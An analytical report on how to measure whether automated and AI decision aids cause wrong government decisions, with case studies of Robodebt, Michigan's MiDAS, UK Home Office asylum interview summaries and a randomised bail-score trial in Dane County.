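A check as lenient as the Board's would be bad at detecting harm from AI. Suppose a drafting tool made the reasoning defective in a further 6% of decisions. If the attorneys catch one defect in six and raise no false alarms, the reported accuracy rate falls by only one percentage point. The Board puts the margin of error on its yearly figure at about 1.5 points, so the drop could easily be mistaken for chance variation.

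### Judges who hear similar cases

VA has long accepted that equally competent staff can reach different decisions from the same evidence, as GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002) noted. In 2023, the Board of Veterans' Appeals still did not check whether its judges were consistent with one another, and it disagreed with GAO's recommendation that it do so.

Random assignment lets researchers measure judges' consistency without re-reading any files. If a clerk distributes a court's cases at random, each judge receives a similar mix of strong and weak ones, so judges who apply the same standard should grant about the same share. TRAC, a Syracuse University centre that compiles US immigration court records, makes this argument about those courts in *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*. It compares the method to a drug trial, with asylum seekers as the patients and judges as the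 treatments.

The best-known study of these differences is *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag. *Asylum grant rates by judge's gender and previous work experience* (Pickens, 2019) charts its finding that female judges granted asylum 54% of the time and male judges 37%. The comparison is national, and courts in different cities receive applicants from different countries, so part of the gap could come from where the judges sat.

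Comparisons within one court are stronger. In later figures from Punjab Outlook's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges*, the gap between the highest and lowest denial rates was 83 percentage points in Newark and 80 in Boston. More recently, the Star Tribune reported that immigration judges nationwide approved 35% of asylum applications between 2018 and 2023, while one judge in Minnesota approved 11%.

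Chance alone produces some gap between judges' grant rates, and the gap between the highest and lowest rates tends to be wider in courts with more judges. If 30 judges with identical standards each heard 100 cases, and 35% of all cases deserved a grant, the highest grant rate would typically be about 20 percentage points above the lowest. A gap of 80 points is far too large to be due to chance, although a court could also produce a large gap by giving one judge mostly applicants without lawyers.

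If cases in Newark were randomly assigned, its strictest and most generous judges would have disagreed on at least 83 of every 100 cases had they both decided the same ones. If each case has a right answer, one judge is wrong whenever they disagree, so together they would make at least 83 mistakes in 200 decisions. The gap between their grant rates does not show who made those mistakes. The strict judge may be refusing genuine refugees, the generous judge may be granting asylum to people who do not qualify, or both. Equal grant rates would not prove that the judges were right either, since two judges can each grant 35% of cases and choose different people.

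Gaps between judges also change over time without AI. According to TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Continues to Depend on the Judge Assigned*, they narrowed somewhat after the immigration courts improved training and supervision, but had widened markedly again by 2016. A before-and-after comparison would therefore be as unreliable here as it was for naviHealth. AI could also narrow the gaps without improving decisions, by leading every judge to make the same mistake.

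### Robodebt: one mistake in every case

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which tried to recover welfare overpayments, was consistently wrong. It used simple arithmetic instead of AI, and most debts went out without an official looking at them, so it was not decision support. But people's appeals against their debts gave the government good evidence of the mistake about three years before the scheme stopped.

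Many Australians on benefits work part-time or casually and must report their income every fortnight, because it affects how much they receive. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024) describes how Robodebt checked these reports. It took a person's income for the year, or for a period of employment, from tax office records and averaged it across the fortnights. If the average was higher than the reported income, the person had to explain the difference. The department raised a debt, plus a 10% recovery fee, against anyone who did not reply or whose explanation it rejected.

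A student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half. If the tax record shows only the annual total of A$13,000, averaging gives A$500 for each of the 26 fortnights. The student correctly reported no income while on benefits, but appears to have hidden A$500 in each of those 13 fortnights.

Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed the most suspicious files and often asked employers for details. Under the new scheme, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. In December 2014, before the scheme began, the government's lawyers had advised that averaging was inconsistent with the law.

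People who disputed a debt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Between 2016 and 2022, the tribunal's first tier questioned the use of income averaging in 431 decisions and accepted it in about 114. People who appeal may not be typical of everyone with a debt, so the 79% share of decisions that questioned averaging may not apply to all debts, but the reasons for the decisions mattered more than the percentage. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. That reasoning applied to every debt calculated this way, whether or not the person had appealed.

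The 114 favourable decisions made the tribunal look more divided over averaging than it was. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports the Royal Commission's finding that the members who made them, unlike Carney, did not consider the law that determined whether averaging was allowed. The department still used the disagreement among members to justify carrying on.

Few people outside the department knew about the rulings, because the tribunal held first-tier hearings in private and did not publish the decisions. An appeal would have moved a case to the second tier, which usually did publish, but the department never appealed a ruling against averaging. Its lawyers concluded that Carney had made no legal error, and a May 2018 recommendation against challenging another ruling included a warning that doing so would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". According to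 the Goulburn Post, Carney told the Royal Commission that in his long experience the department "rapidly appealed" when a major policy was at stake.

The scheme also passed an outside investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government and found in April 2017 that it complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later concluded that a senior official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. It also found that another official, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled colleagues while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015, and it cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

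The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging were unlawful. In 2020 it settled a class action and cancelled the debts that relied on averaging. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that averaging, as the scheme used it, was inaccurate and unlawful. It also found that because the tribunal's decisions were unpublished, the department could keep them from other applicants and from tribunal members hearing similar cases.

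### MiDAS: checking the cases that nobody appealed

Michigan made a similar mistake with unemployment benefits. Between October 2013 and August 2015, its computer system, MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System), flagged suspected fraud and in many cases issued the finding without human involvement.

The error rate usually quoted for MiDAS, 93%, comes from a first, partial review. The state looked at 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The state then reviewed the rest. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 fraud penalties that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589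 that it had referred to an investigator, or about 70% overall.

This review gives the share of unappealed decisions that were wrong, a figure missing from the data on nursing denials. Another 4,955 fraud cases, about 7% of the total, had gone through appeals. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports a state audit in which only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding. The table compares these figures with those for Medicare Advantage in 2019.

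| | Medicare Advantage denials, 2019 | Michigan fraud findings, 2013–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Share appealed | 7.5% | about 7% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | just over 80% | about 92% |
| Share of unappealed decisions that reviewers considered wrong | roughly 8–14% | about 70% |

The shares appealed were almost the same and both appeal success rates were high, but the unappealed decisions differed enormously. A deployer who saw only the first two rows could not have told these situations apart. In Michigan, many people missed the appeal deadline because the agency had not properly notified them of the accusation.

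The reasons for the reversals were informative here too. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that, partway through the review of cases with staff involvement, 72% of reversals involved wages that the agency had averaged over a whole quarter. Someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could therefore appear to have worked in March. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this averaging.

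In most of the reversed cases, which these figures count as "wrong," people had received money to which they were not entitled but had not meant to commit fraud. The agency also reversed averaged-wage cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often did not. Some reversals therefore mean only that the agency could not prove fraud, which was still a good reason to withdraw an accusation that carried heavy penalties.

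Having a person involved was not much of a safeguard, since the agency later withdrew nearly half of the findings made with an investigator involved. We cannot conclude from the 85% and the 44% that investigators prevented about half of the computer's mistakes, because the computer did not refer cases at random, and those it sent to investigators may have been stronger to begin with.

### Would better statistics have helped?

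One objection is that these were failures of law and management that monitoring would not have fixed. This objection is strong for Robodebt. Officials had legal advice against averaging before the scheme started, and two of them misled other parts of government. Staff also knew about the tribunal defeats. One exhibit listed by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme has as its title an email subject line about a third debt that the tribunal had set aside, followed by "now there's a fourth!". In August 2018 an outside law firm gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that averaging was not permissible, and the department neither finalised the advice nor acted on it. A better chart of reversals would probably not have changed the minds of people who had seen all this.

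The Board of Veterans' Appeals also had plenty of statistics. It tracked why the court returned cases but did not analyse the underlying causes, and officials told GAO that reducing these returns was not their goal. *Due process and mass adjudication*, the companion article to the quality review study, concludes that the Board used its review to reassure Congress. A misleading statistic made matters worse by giving an impression of accuracy that discouraged a closer look.

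But the objection depends on everyone who could have intervened already knowing about the tribunal decisions against averaging. The Royal Commission found that the secretary of the responsible department, who had a legal duty to take account of relevant tribunal decisions, never heard about them. The manager of the appeals branch had not read a key ruling either. In The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), she explained that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year. A monthly count of lost cases, sorted by the tribunal's reason, would have shown the pattern without anyone having to read every decision, and someone could then have read a few of the rulings behind it.

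Michigan's experience also suggests that a published number can help. The agency had already stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases on its own in August 2015. When the 93% figure came out in late 2016, Representative Sander Levin used it to demand a review of all the remaining cases, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. The state finished that review the following summer and began refunding more than $20.8 million.

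Monitoring helps most when the results reach someone who did not build the system and has the power to stop it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that staff tell senior officials about significant tribunal decisions, and that the tribunal's successor publish them. The bill for the new tribunal went further by requiring its president to inform ministers about systemic problems. Kyrou thinks that under such rules the tribunal would have acted on Robodebt by March 2017.

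Even then, a department can avoid an unfavourable ruling by settling first, as Kyrou acknowledges. According to the University of Sydney (2023), the Australian government did this in May 2019, when it cancelled the disputed debt in the first Federal Court challenge to Robodebt just as the case was coming up for hearing. A deployer's count of lost appeals should therefore include the cases it conceded before a ruling.

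## AI summaries in UK asylum decisions: sampling errors without a comparison group

The Home Office, the British ministry that decides asylum claims, now gives all its asylum caseworkers interview summaries written by a language model. Its specialists have checked a sample and failed about 22% of it. The model can make a different mistake each time, and applicants never see the summaries. Robodebt, by contrast, applied one faulty rule to everybody, so a single tribunal ruling could reveal the mistake in every case. Nobody knows how many wrong decisions result from the summaries, partly because the Home Office no longer has a comparison group.

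The Home Office uses two tools. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses the transcript of an applicant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. Asylum Policy Search is a chat interface that answers caseworkers' questions about conditions in an applicant's home country, using Home Office policy notes. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation that wants both tools suspended, reports that they run on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Policy search reached all decision-makers in July 2025, and the summaries followed in April 2026.

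### How a summary can influence a decision without recommending one

Neither tool recommends granting or refusing a claim, but a summary affects which facts a caseworker notices first, and perhaps which they remember when they write the decision. Suppose an applicant describes two arrests, gives the wrong year for the second, and corrects herself ten minutes later. A summary might leave out the second arrest, which would weaken her claim. Or it might say that she gave inconsistent dates, which is literally true but makes an ordinary correction look like a reason to disbelieve her.

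An AI summary contains no recommended answer, so its harmful influence is harder to count than in the pathology experiment, where researchers could see whether an expert had moved to the AI's side of a threshold. The way to measure a summary's effect is to compare decisions made with and without it.

Omissions are especially hard to spot. The pilot summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from, so a caseworker who doubted a point had to search for it, and a missing fact gave them nothing to search for. Applicants would know what was missing, but Illingworth (2026) points out in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that they are allowed to correct only the interview record, not the summary. Policy search can lose information twice because the country notes it summarises are already condensed, and Open Rights Group calls the results "summaries of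 summaries".

Caseworkers who carried out the interview themselves have a better chance of noticing a gap in the summary. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), a report by the independent inspector of the Home Office's border and immigration work, includes a July 2025 survey of 252 decision-makers. About 73% said their unit always or often used the "interview-decide" model, in which the same person interviews the applicant and decides the claim. When someone else did the interview, the caseworker may know the applicant only through the documents.

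### What the pilot could detect

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots of both tools, each with a comparison group. The ministry chose the participating units because they were available, and participants logged their own cases.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates (2024) | May–June and September–October | October–December |
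| Decision-makers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Decision-makers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

Quality assessors also reviewed some decisions from each group and upheld similar proportions, so the Home Office concluded that the tools had not affected decision quality.

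Among the summaries, this conclusion covers only those that had already passed a check. Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker could see it and removed the 9% they considered inaccurate or incomplete. Those cases went ahead without a summary. The check protected applicants, but it also meant the pilot could not show what happens when a caseworker relies on a bad summary. The Home Office could have found out safely by giving the rejected summaries to caseworkers re-deciding closed cases as an exercise.

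The removals may also have exaggerated the time saving. If long or confused interviews tend to produce bad summaries, the cases that kept their summaries were easier on average than those in the comparison group. The evaluation does not explain how it counted the removed cases.

Even for good summaries, the pilot was too small to rule out serious harm. The evaluation does not report how many decisions assessors reviewed. Around that time, assessors judged that about 7% of asylum decisions had probably reached the wrong outcome. If they had reviewed all 429 cases logged in the pilot, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a rise only if that share had climbed to about 18%, by the usual formula for comparing two proportions.

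The Home Office looked for over-reliance by interviewing 11 users of the summaries, none of whom felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions. But caseworkers could not have reported omissions they didn't know about.

The evaluation also reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. Only 26 people answered the survey, so the 23% is probably six people. In April 2026, a week before the summaries went live, an MP asked about the tools' error rates. The responsible minister, Norris (2026), gave the pilot's 9% and 23% in a written answer, *Asylum*. The 23% measures users' confidence in summaries that specialists had already approved, so it is not an error rate.

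The summaries saved caseworkers 23 minutes, or 32%, which implies that reviewing a transcript normally took about 72 minutes and took about 49 with a summary. Illingworth argues that summaries save time only to the extent that people read them in place of the transcript. That is plausible but not certain, because some users described the summary as a refresher, and a caseworker who already knows the outline of an interview may reread it faster. The evaluation has no data on how much of each transcript people read.

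### The 203 summaries checked since the rollout

The summaries went live on 27 April 2026. According to Illingworth, who cites the Home Office's response to a freedom of information request, its specialists have since checked 203 of them. They passed 139 and failed 45, which leaves 19 unexplained. If the 203 were a random sample, the failure rate among all summaries, with a 95% confidence interval, is

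45/203 ± 1.96 × √(0.22 × 0.78 / 203),

or 22%, with a range of roughly 17% to 28%. Leaving out the 19 unexplained summaries raises the estimate to 24%, and counting them all as failures raises it to 32%. If specialists picked summaries that looked doubtful, or simply those that were easiest to obtain, the range could be badly wrong.

Specialists also re-reviewed 56 summaries that had failed or been flagged. They failed 30 and cleared 26. *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, published by the immigration law information service EIN, reports the campaigners' calculation that 15% of the sample failed at this stage. If the second reviewers were right, the plausible range for the failure rate is about 11% to 20%. The number of cleared summaries suggests that specialists often disagree about what a bad summary is.

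Open Rights Group considers both rates significantly higher than the pilot's 9%, but the Home Office used a different test in the pilot, where missing information was grounds for removing a summary. Specialists now score summaries on five criteria, and a summary fails if they consider it not useful for getting to know the case or give it 2 or less for factual consistency. They also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score alone cannot fail a summary. The comparison therefore does not show that the summaries have become worse, and the 22% may not include every summary with serious omissions.

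Open Rights Group also reports that specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. This percentage is less reliable than the count of 203 because the Home Office has not published the total number of summaries. The campaigners instead divided 203 by an estimated 70,000 cases, based on an average of 17,515 a month. That estimate looks too high, because *Asylum statistics*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Kirk-Wade, 2026), reports 69,800 applications in the whole year to June 2026. One summary for each new application would make about 23,000 in four months, and 203 would be about 0.9% of them.

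The dispute over this percentage matters less than it seems to, because the margin of error depends almost entirely on the number of summaries checked. It would be nearly the same for 203 out of 23,000 as for 203 out of 70,000. Specialists would have to check about 800 summaries to halve it.

Caseworkers can report a bad summary by email, but Illingworth found that the inbox had received only seven reports in four months. Even if the tool had produced only 10,000 summaries by then, a 22% failure rate would mean about 2,200 bad ones. Caseworkers are either missing most of the faults or not reporting them, so the small number of complaints doesn't show that the summaries are reliable.

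Even less information is available about policy search. In April, Norris told Parliament that specialists were still testing it. According to EIN, his successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in a letter that the testing had ended by August.

### From a bad summary to a wrong decision

A failed summary does not imply a wrong decision. The caseworker may have found the missing fact in the transcript, or the mistake may have concerned something that did not matter to the claim. The share of all decisions that bad summaries turn from right to wrong is

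f × d,

where f is the share of summaries that are bad and d is the share of those bad summaries that cause a wrong decision. The sample suggests that f is about 22%, but nobody has measured d. If careful reading of the transcript keeps d down to 1%, bad summaries spoil about 2 decisions in every 1,000. If d is 25%, they spoil 55. The pilot could have provided some evidence on d, but the specialists had removed the cases that it needed.

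This calculation still leaves out summaries that passed despite an important omission. It also leaves out any benefit, such as a good summary including something that a tired caseworker might overlook on page 40 of a transcript.

Home Office assessors review about 2% of asylum decisions and score each from 1 to 5. Tuckett's analysis of the main adult asylum units found that, in the year to October 2025, before the summaries went live, assessors rated 54% of the decisions they reviewed satisfactory and 40% unsatisfactory but with the right outcome. They thought the other 6% had probably reached the wrong outcome. Because many decisions already had flaws, a flawed decision made after April 2026 is not in itself evidence against the summaries.

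Illingworth criticises these reviews for not covering the summary itself. An assessor who has not read the summary is less likely to overlook the same facts as the caseworker, but cannot tell whether the summary left out a fact the caseworker missed. Senior caseworkers who checked the assessors' work found only 38% of the assessments of decisions satisfactory.

### Why earlier decisions are a poor comparison group

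The Home Office could compare scores from before and after April 2026, but much else was changing. The share of satisfactory decisions had already risen from 45% in 2023–24 to 51% in 2024–25. A quality improvement plan began in March 2025, and further gains from it could hide harm from the summaries. Decision-makers were also leaving at a rate of 42% a year between April 2024 and May 2025.

The claims also changed. EIN's *Asylum claims decline by 21% in year ending June 2026* reports that the grant rate for Syrians fell from 98% to 10%. A shift that large may make caseworkers' decisions harder and raise their error rate even without AI.

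The Home Office also cannot assume that earlier decisions were made without AI. In the inspector's survey, 38 of the 252 decision-makers said they had used AI tools other than the two official ones. Inspectors found evidence that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters. If the comparison group also used AI, the comparison will tend to understate the effect of the official tool.

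Another option is to compare caseworkers who use the summaries with those who have access but ignore them. Open Rights Group says the tools are used in every asylum decision, but caseworkers with access to a tool don't always use it. Only 38% of the decision-makers in the inspector's survey had used policy search, although every unit had it by then. However, caseworkers who choose to use a tool may be newer, busier or more confident with computers, and may make different mistakes for those reasons.

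The Home Office's main adult asylum operation has 15 decision-making units, and before April it had the better option of introducing the summaries in a few units at a time. The units still waiting would have served as a comparison group over the same months, with the same changes in policy and applicants' nationalities. Withholding summaries from randomly chosen cases would have been better still.

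### Why appeals cannot fill the gap

People whose asylum claims the Home Office refuses can appeal to a tribunal. Before the hearing, a Home Office team reviews a limited number of these refusals and withdraws some. Tuckett reports that 74% of the refusals the team withdrew in 2024 were wrong or partly flawed. That makes these withdrawals more informative than UnitedHealth's concessions on nearly every nursing appeal, for which the insurer published no reasons.

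Selection is also less of a problem than it was for nursing care, because most refused applicants appeal. Kirk-Wade reports that 76% did so between 2004 and 2021, and that 33% of appeals with a ruling succeeded. If all those appeals had reached a ruling and the tribunal were always right, between 25% and 49% of refusals would have been wrong. The same calculation gave a range of 17% to 99% for nursing denials.

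But a narrower range for wrong refusals does not show how many the summaries caused. The Home Office does not tell applicants that it used AI on their claims, so their lawyers have little reason to ask for the summary or to argue that it left something out. A judge may allow an appeal because the applicant's account of a second arrest is convincing, without anyone finding out why the caseworker overlooked it. The rulings would therefore not show what caused the error, unlike those in Robodebt.

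Rulings also arrive late. New appeals rose from about 8,000 in 2022–23 to well over 29,000 in 2023–24, according to Tuckett, and the queue for hearings has grown. After the Home Office changed its case management system, it could not send appeal results back to the units that had made the decisions. It expected to fix this by the end of 2025. Until it does, a unit that keeps losing appeals over the same kind of oversight may not find out.

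As with nursing care, wrong approvals don't show up in appeals. A summary could cause a wrong approval by leaving out a contradiction. In August and September 2025, a Home Office team examined 47 grants and found that 37 (79%) lacked enough evidence for a decision, so those grants were probably wrong. This was one small exercise, and its rate is so far from the 6% in routine sampling that the two checks may have used different standards or covered different kinds of cases.

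### What the Home Office and its critics disagree about

The Home Office's main defence is that people make the decisions. Norris told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence about a claimant before they decide. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying the tools "cannot be used in isolation". The Home Office also says it monitors the tools regularly and will publish updated evaluations.

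Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing co-written by an Open Rights Group campaigner, object that caseworkers do not have to verify the AI's output against its source. Both accounts can be true, because a caseworker can read the summary and then the whole transcript without comparing the two. The summary may also affect which parts of the transcript seem important. The rule probably prevents some mistakes, but the Home Office has published no evidence on how often caseworkers follow it or how many errors they catch when they do. Caseworkers also work under pressure. In the inspector's survey, 84% of respondents thought senior managers put quantity ahead of quality.

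Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools and commission an independent audit of their accuracy in live use. According to EIN's summary of a legal opinion the group commissioned, parts of the ministry's use of AI are likely to be unlawful, particularly where applicants do not know about it. Telling applicants would also help with monitoring. An applicant who could read the summary could point out a missing arrest before the decision, and counting these corrections would give a new indication of how often summaries omit important facts. Some applicants would ask for changes that were not corrections, so specialists would still have to check the requests against the transcript.

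The campaigners' evidence against the claimed time savings is weaker. EIN reports that they found monthly decisions since April were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, while the average time from interview to decision rose by 29%. This is another before-and-after comparison. Applications fell over the year and the backlog shrank, so caseworkers may have had fewer claims to decide.

The borders inspector has not taken a position on suspension. Tuckett found that the "effectiveness and reliability" of policy search "were varied", but finished the inspection before the summaries went live. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the WIRED report, the inspectorate has asked Open Rights Group for more information while it plans next year's work, and will not confirm in advance what it will inspect.

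WIRED also reported that in July a judge accused the Home Office of citing an "AI hallucinated" document when it refused a Moroccan woman's claim. It is unclear whether either official tool was involved. An appeal is more likely to catch this kind of mistake than a fact missing from an internal summary, because a judge can check whether a cited document exists, but the refusal letter does not show what the summary left out.

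OpenAI told WIRED that it will retire GPT-4 in January. If that includes the version the Home Office uses, the 22% failure rate will soon apply to a model that caseworkers no longer use. The Home Office will then need a new sample. If it moves some units to the replacement before others, it can at least compare decisions made with the two models.

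## Bail hearings in Dane County: a randomised test with missing outcomes

Dane County, Wisconsin, had the comparison group that the Home Office gave up. For two and a half years, the judge at its bail hearings saw a computed risk score in about half of the cases, chosen at random, and decided the rest without it. The county still had the problem of selective labels, because when a judge keeps someone in jail, nobody learns how that person would have behaved if released. But random assignment makes it possible to measure how much the score changed the number of wrong decisions, even though the number itself is unknown.

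### The score and the hearing

The score is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the foundation Arnold Ventures paid researchers to develop. It is a simple points system, a much older kind of tool than a language model. It uses a person's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race or gender. It rates the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and flags some people as more likely to be arrested for a violent crime.

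*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* lists the points used to score the risk of missed court dates. A pending charge adds 1 point and a past conviction adds 1. One missed date in the past two years adds 2, two or more add 4, and an older missed date adds 1. A total of 0 gives the lowest score and a total of 7 the highest. A second formula, which Dane County adapted to its own policies, turns the scores into a recommendation for either a signature bond, where the person signs a promise and goes home without paying, or cash bail, where they stay in jail unless they deposit a set amount with the court.

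*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) reports that the hearings typically lasted three to seven minutes. A prosecutor and a public defender both spoke. In cases with the score, staff gave a printed report to the judge and both lawyers, and the judge was free to ignore it. One court commissioner, Jason Hanson, was the judge in the vast majority of hearings. He called the PSA "the best tool I have" and told the researchers he would be "astonished" if it made no difference to crime, missed court dates or time in jail.

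Cases with even numbers got the report and cases with odd numbers did not. Everyone in the courtroom could see the case number, so mistakes were easy to spot. The assignment is effectively random as long as the clerk who numbers the cases does not choose who gets an even number. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and researchers followed each person for two years. It was the first randomised trial of the PSA, though such trials are common in medicine and have tested AI in Kenyan clinics and Swedish breast cancer screening.

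### Why bail hides the outcome

A judge can err by releasing a person who then commits a crime or by detaining a person who would not have committed one. The county can see the first mistake in its arrest records, but no record shows the second.

Comparing crime rates alone can therefore mislead. Suppose a useless score makes a judge nervous, so he detains an extra ten people in every hundred, chosen roughly at random. Crime by released people will fall because fewer people are free, and the score will look like a success. To tell whether decisions improved, the county must also know how many of the extra detentions were needless.

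Cash bail complicates this slightly, because some people pay and go home. The records show what they did next, but they had money at stake, so they might have behaved differently on a signature bond. To keep the argument simple, we first assume that the judge either releases people or detains them.

### How the unknown share cancels

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* shows how to compare needless detentions between the two groups without observing any of them. Let d be the share of arrested people the judge detains, h the share the judge releases who then offend, and π the share who would offend if released. The county can measure d and h but not π, which depends on what detained people would have done if released.

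Everyone who would offend if released is either released or detained. The released ones make up h, so the share who are in detention and would have offended is π − h. All other detentions are needless. Their share, n, is

n = d − (π − h) = d − π + h.

Now write this once for cases with the advice and once for cases without it. Random assignment gives both groups the same π, apart from chance differences, so π disappears when we subtract:

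n(with) − n(without) = [d(with) − d(without)] + [h(with) − h(without)].

The false-alarm term dropped out of the comparison of flag rates for the same reason. (The published article prints the sign of one intermediate step the wrong way round, but its final formula is correct.)

An invented example has 100 people in each group:

| | Without advice | With advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detained (d) | 30 | 34 | +4 |
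| Released and offended (h) | 12 | 11 | −1 |
| Needlessly detained (d − π + h) | 42 − π | 45 − π | +3 |

The advice leads to four more detentions but prevents only one offence. That means one fewer harmful release and three more needless detentions, so the total number of mistakes rises by two.

We can infer very little from the data about how good the judge is overall. Of the 100 people the judge assessed without advice, 12 were released and offended, 58 were released and did not offend, and 30 were detained. The number who would offend if released is therefore between 12 and 42, and anywhere from none to all of the 30 detentions could be needless. Whatever the true number of needless detentions is, the advice adds three more.

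A bank could use the same calculation for mortgages without having to lend to people it had refused. It would show its AI's recommendation to loan officers for a random half of applications, then count refusals and defaults in each half.

### What the trial found

The published analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the trial's cases. The judge's decision matched the formula's recommendation in 69.9% of cases when he had not seen it and 75.5% when he had. The difference of 5.6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 9.7, so the report influenced him.

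The judge set cash bail about as often with the score (25.6% of cases) as without it (25.2%). But the share of people who got a signature bond and were then arrested again was 1.9 points higher with the score, according to Shin's *Replication Codes for Does AI help humans make better decisions?*. By the formula, these changes add up to about 2.3 more cases of needless bail per 100 (0.4 + 1.9). With the score, the judge seems to have picked out fewer of the people who would be arrested again.

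The table gives Shin's main estimates, which adjust for small differences between the groups. The confidence intervals are calculated from the standard errors, and the upper limits in the bottom row come from adding the two rows above.

| Change in mistakes per 100 cases | Judge with score, compared with judge alone (95% interval) | Score alone, compared with judge alone (possible range) | Score alone, compared with judge with score (possible range) |
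|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new arrest | +1.8 (−1.8 to +5.4) | −4.0 to +2.0 | −5.8 to +0.2 |
| Needless cash bail | +2.4 (−1.9 to +6.7) | +6.7 to +12.7 | +4.2 to +10.2 |
| All mistakes | +4.2 (−2.8 to +11.2) | +2.7 to +14.7 | −1.6 to +10.4 |

The estimates for the judge with the score all point towards harm, but none is statistically significant. The article's conclusion that the score does not improve the judge's decisions is too strong, and its description of the estimates as relatively precise is hard to accept. The interval for all mistakes runs from about 3 fewer per 100 cases to 11 more, and a trial with this standard error would have an 80% chance of detecting a change only if it were at least about 10 per 100. Shin is more cautious, saying that the data illustrate the methods and should not be used to draw substantive conclusions.

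The researchers also looked for cases in which showing the report would help, and found them only among people with fairly high scores on both scales and a violence flag. Showing the report only in those cases would reduce mistakes by about 1 per 100 compared with never showing it.

Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report that in the full trial, new criminal activity occurred in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without it. The score did affect some decisions. Among people with a new-arrest score of 5, the share who got a signature bond fell from 58% to 45%. The researchers conclude that the PSA "simply had no effect" on outcomes. They suggest this is because the PSA did not separate risky people from safe ones very well in Dane County, and because bail itself seems to change the behaviour of only about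 5% of people.

This comparison covers everyone in the trial, whatever the judge decided, so it does not measure needless bail. If bail changes so little behaviour, a judge could set it for entirely the wrong people without changing the crime rate much.

### Would the score do better without the judge?

The trial had no group in which the score alone determined bail, so the last two columns of the table give ranges. In 20.7% of the cases without the score, the formula recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond, so the defendants' behaviour on a signature bond is known. In 9.4%, the formula recommended a signature bond and the judge set cash bail, so nobody knows what the defendants would have done on a signature bond. The ranges cover every possible outcome for this second group. They don't include sampling error, which would make them wider.

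Even so, the score alone would have produced significantly more needless bail than the judge alone. One reason is that the formula is stricter. In cases where the judge didn't see the score, the formula recommended cash bail 36.5% of the time, while the judge set it 25.2% of the time. The same PSA scores might do better with a higher cut-off for cash bail, so the result partly reflects the cut-off the county chose.

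The researchers ran the same comparison with Llama 3, an open-source language model, and it was also harsher than the judge. This is weak evidence about what AI could do now, because Llama 3 is far behind current models and was given only the PSA's inputs. The judge also had the police affidavit and heard from the defence about the person's job and family.

### Where random assignment was not enough

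The cancellation depends on the score affecting people's behaviour only through the judge's bail decision. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* says the design guarantees this, but Greiner and colleagues' account of the county gives reason to doubt it.

The main problem is that released people in the two groups may have been supervised differently, even when the judge made the same decision. The county's pretrial office checks on some released people by phone or in person. It normally took the level of supervision from the printed report in cases with the score, and used its own judgement in the others.

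Suppose the judge decides every case identically in both groups, but closer supervision in the score group prevents one offence per 100 people. Then h falls by one and d stays the same, so the formula wrongly shows one fewer needless detention. In Dane County the bias could go either way, because closer supervision may prevent crime but may also help police detect it.

The judge also usually mentioned the score aloud when he announced his decision. The article lists this as a possible violation, since hearing the score might affect how a person behaves. That effect is probably small compared with that of supervision. A deployer could avoid both problems by keeping the advice from everyone except the decision-maker until the outcome is known.

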